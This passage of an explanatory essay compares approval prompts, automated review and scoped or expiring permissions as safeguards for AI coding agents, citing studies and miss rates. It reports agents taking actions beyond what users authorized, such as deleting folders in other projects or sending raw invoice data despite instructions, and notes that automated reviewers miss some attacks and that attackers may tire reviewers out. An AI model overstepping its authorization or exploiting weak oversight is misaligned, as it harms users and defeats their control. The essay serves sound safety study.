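Anthropic ran the experiment to support a change it was about to make, and it chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and knew less about what a command might destroy. Programmers protecting their own work might do better, or they might do worse after months of approval prompts. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands automated review blocked in this test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

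Its other evidence is less convincing. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones, compared with 2.4 percent of those under automated review. But this is weak evidence about all sessions, because the systems may have flagged the two kinds at different rates. If they had flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of automated ones, the harmful sessions found would have made up 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all automated ones, so automated review would have looked slightly worse.

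Automated review also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with invented attacks. It missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic improved it and 7 percent afterward. Anthropic warns that these attacks were harder than ordinary use, so the figures are not the miss rate on real work.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger gap. The researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and marked 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, such as deleting a folder in a different project. Claude Code's automated review stopped 6 of them. The researchers say the review was never designed to track what a user had authorized, and many of those actions may have been harmless. They were also testing their own system, which was built for this purpose. Still, a user who expects automated review to keep an agent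 inside one project could be badly surprised.

### A default that people keep but don't read

The ask-first setting would stop 13.6 percent of dangerous commands if every user kept it and answered prompts as the testers did. Automated review would stop as many if only 15 percent of users kept it and the rest had no protection.

These figures are rough, but the gap is so large that even considerable error would not close it. If real programmers were three times as careful as the testers, they would catch about 41 percent, still less than half of what automated review caught. For people who answer dozens of prompts a day, asking for approval of nearly everything is therefore not worth keeping as the main safeguard when a reasonably good automated reviewer is available.

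Ask-first may still be worthwhile for someone who gets three prompts a day and recognizes the files involved, since that person has had less chance to form the habit. It also lets users redirect an agent that has misunderstood them, a benefit the experiment didn't measure. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on).

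An unread prompt can also do harm, because it leaves a record that the user approved a deletion they never read.

### Comparing the alternatives

Designers have proposed several ways to make caution more bearable or more effective. Most of them rely on the user to refuse something.

| Design | How it could help | Does it protect someone who approves every prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Saves attention for risky actions | No |
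| Prompts that show consequences | Makes risk easier to judge | No |
| Limited standing grants | Saves effort without approving everything | No |
| Rules written in advance | Settles decisions before the user is busy | Only if the rule is "never" |
| Expiring grants | Restores protection if the user does nothing | No |
| Settings fixed by an employer | Removes the user's choice | Only if the setting blocks actions |

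Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer 5 actions a day with one that sends 500. In the second, routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs, even though most people would call it the safer system. The safest number of requests is therefore below the maximum. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues for sending people only high-impact or uncertain actions. The report also cites Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may deliberately tire reviewers out, which would be harder if the system limited its requests.

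The tester results suggest that showing fewer prompts would help only a little by itself. Even if it kept everyone at the early rate of 17 percent, the system would have to show them at least 80 percent of the dangerous commands just to match the overall rate of 13.6 percent. Fewer prompts also won't help if the remaining ones don't show what a command will do, as in some of the file-misuse reports Zhong and colleagues collected.

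**Prompts that show consequences.** Some risks aren't visible in any single command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the user knows where the contents came from.

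The researchers had 80 volunteers review 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four displays.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
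| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from organizing it around the consequence is uncertain, with a plausible range from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The researchers did not preregister the analysis, and they had only 20 people per display. Half of the requests were harmful, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. That is probably one reason even those with the plainest display refused 45 percent of harmful requests, compared with 13.6 percent for Anthropic's testers.

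The better display takes twice as long as the short one. At 60 prompts a day, it would take users 33 minutes, and they would soon turn it off. At 10 prompts a day, it would take about five and a half minutes, slightly less than 60 prompts would take at 6 seconds each. The display is practical only if something else first removes most of the prompts.

Hossain and colleagues also tried using the software behind the display to block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. They suggest asking a person only when the software lacks the evidence to decide.

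Many agents let a user allow a tool once or always, and "always" covers everything the tool can do. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a system for agents that connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. It offers narrower permissions, such as searching only the current project folder, then approves later actions within that limit and asks again about anything outside it.

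Sixteen people used both ConLeash and a conventional interface, in varying order. They chose some form of "always allow" in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the conventional interface. ConLeash approved 41.9 percent of actions without asking, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it. This is promising evidence that people will accept limits if those limits save them time. But the sample was very small, the developers ran the study themselves, and people's preference for ConLeash doesn't show that they refused the right actions when it asked.

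In the 50 real sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond the user's earlier permission. That is a high rate, but the researchers marked those actions using their own system's definition of a limit. On average, about 6 of the roughly 29 actions in a session crossed a limit, so users would still get several prompts per session, and ConLeash would protect them only if they read those prompts.

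A rule that settles the matter before the agent starts could avoid this problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier, with 113 American adults from outside the software industry. The simulated day had 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

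| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. For private data, "never" would have stopped every unrequested action without blocking anything useful, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask".

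Yan can't explain why people who wrote rules approved more. Having set the rules may have made them feel protected, but that is a guess. The difference between their blocking rate and the automated review group's was also no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. One of the unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group approved and may have welcomed.

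An automated reviewer loses much of its value if it detects a problem and then asks a tired person about it. In the automated review group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users approved nearly half of them. Claude Code's automated review instead blocks a risky action first, and the agent usually looks for another route.

More specific rules may work better. ConLeash's 16 users also wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone, and the system enforced 45 of them. People who do not want to ban all deletions may be willing to ban the one they fear. For actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the work continues unless the user has cancelled it.

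No published experiment appears to have tested expiring permissions for agents, and ConLeash's rules can't express a limit such as "allow for today". The case for expiring permissions rests on inertia. If a user forgets to revoke a permanent grant, it stays in force, so an expiry date ensures that the agent eventually has to ask again.

In the earlier example, a user who gets ten prompts a day for one kind of command has a 1 percent chance of choosing "don't ask again" at each prompt, and so takes about 10 working days to choose it. If that permission lasts one working day, it is in force about 9 percent of the time, and if it lasts 20 days, about 67 percent. But a user who is tired of renewing the permission might choose "don't ask again" at one prompt in five, and then even a one-day permission would be in force 67 percent of the time. Expiry would most help people who granted permission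 for one task and never thought about it again.

Sending people a reminder of their old permissions would probably do much less. Carroll and colleagues describe a mailed survey that asked 1,503 employees who weren't saving in their employer's plan when they intended to join. Of the 123 who answered, 3.3 percent joined within four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who didn't answer. The researchers suggest that employers require non-savers to choose again each year, when they renew their other benefits. An agent could likewise require users to decide again at the start of each project, when what it can reach is most likely to have changed.

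Employers can set Claude Code's default mode for all their staff, turn automated review off, or list actions that automated review must never allow. Garner Health, a US company, made automated review the default for all 550 of its employees. An employer has more reason than an individual user to weigh harm to colleagues, because it pays for the work that both the user and the colleagues lose. It has less reason to count harm to people outside the company.

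Locking staff into ask-first guarantees that the prompts appear, but not that anyone reads them, and some staff may resent it. Blocking a few specific actions, such as deleting shared branches, protects even people who approve everything. Such rules will sometimes stop legitimate work, as the "never" rules in Yan's experiment stopped 11 actions that the task required. Employers therefore need a way to grant exceptions. Requests could go to the colleague whose branches are at risk, who knows what is on them and might get only two a week.
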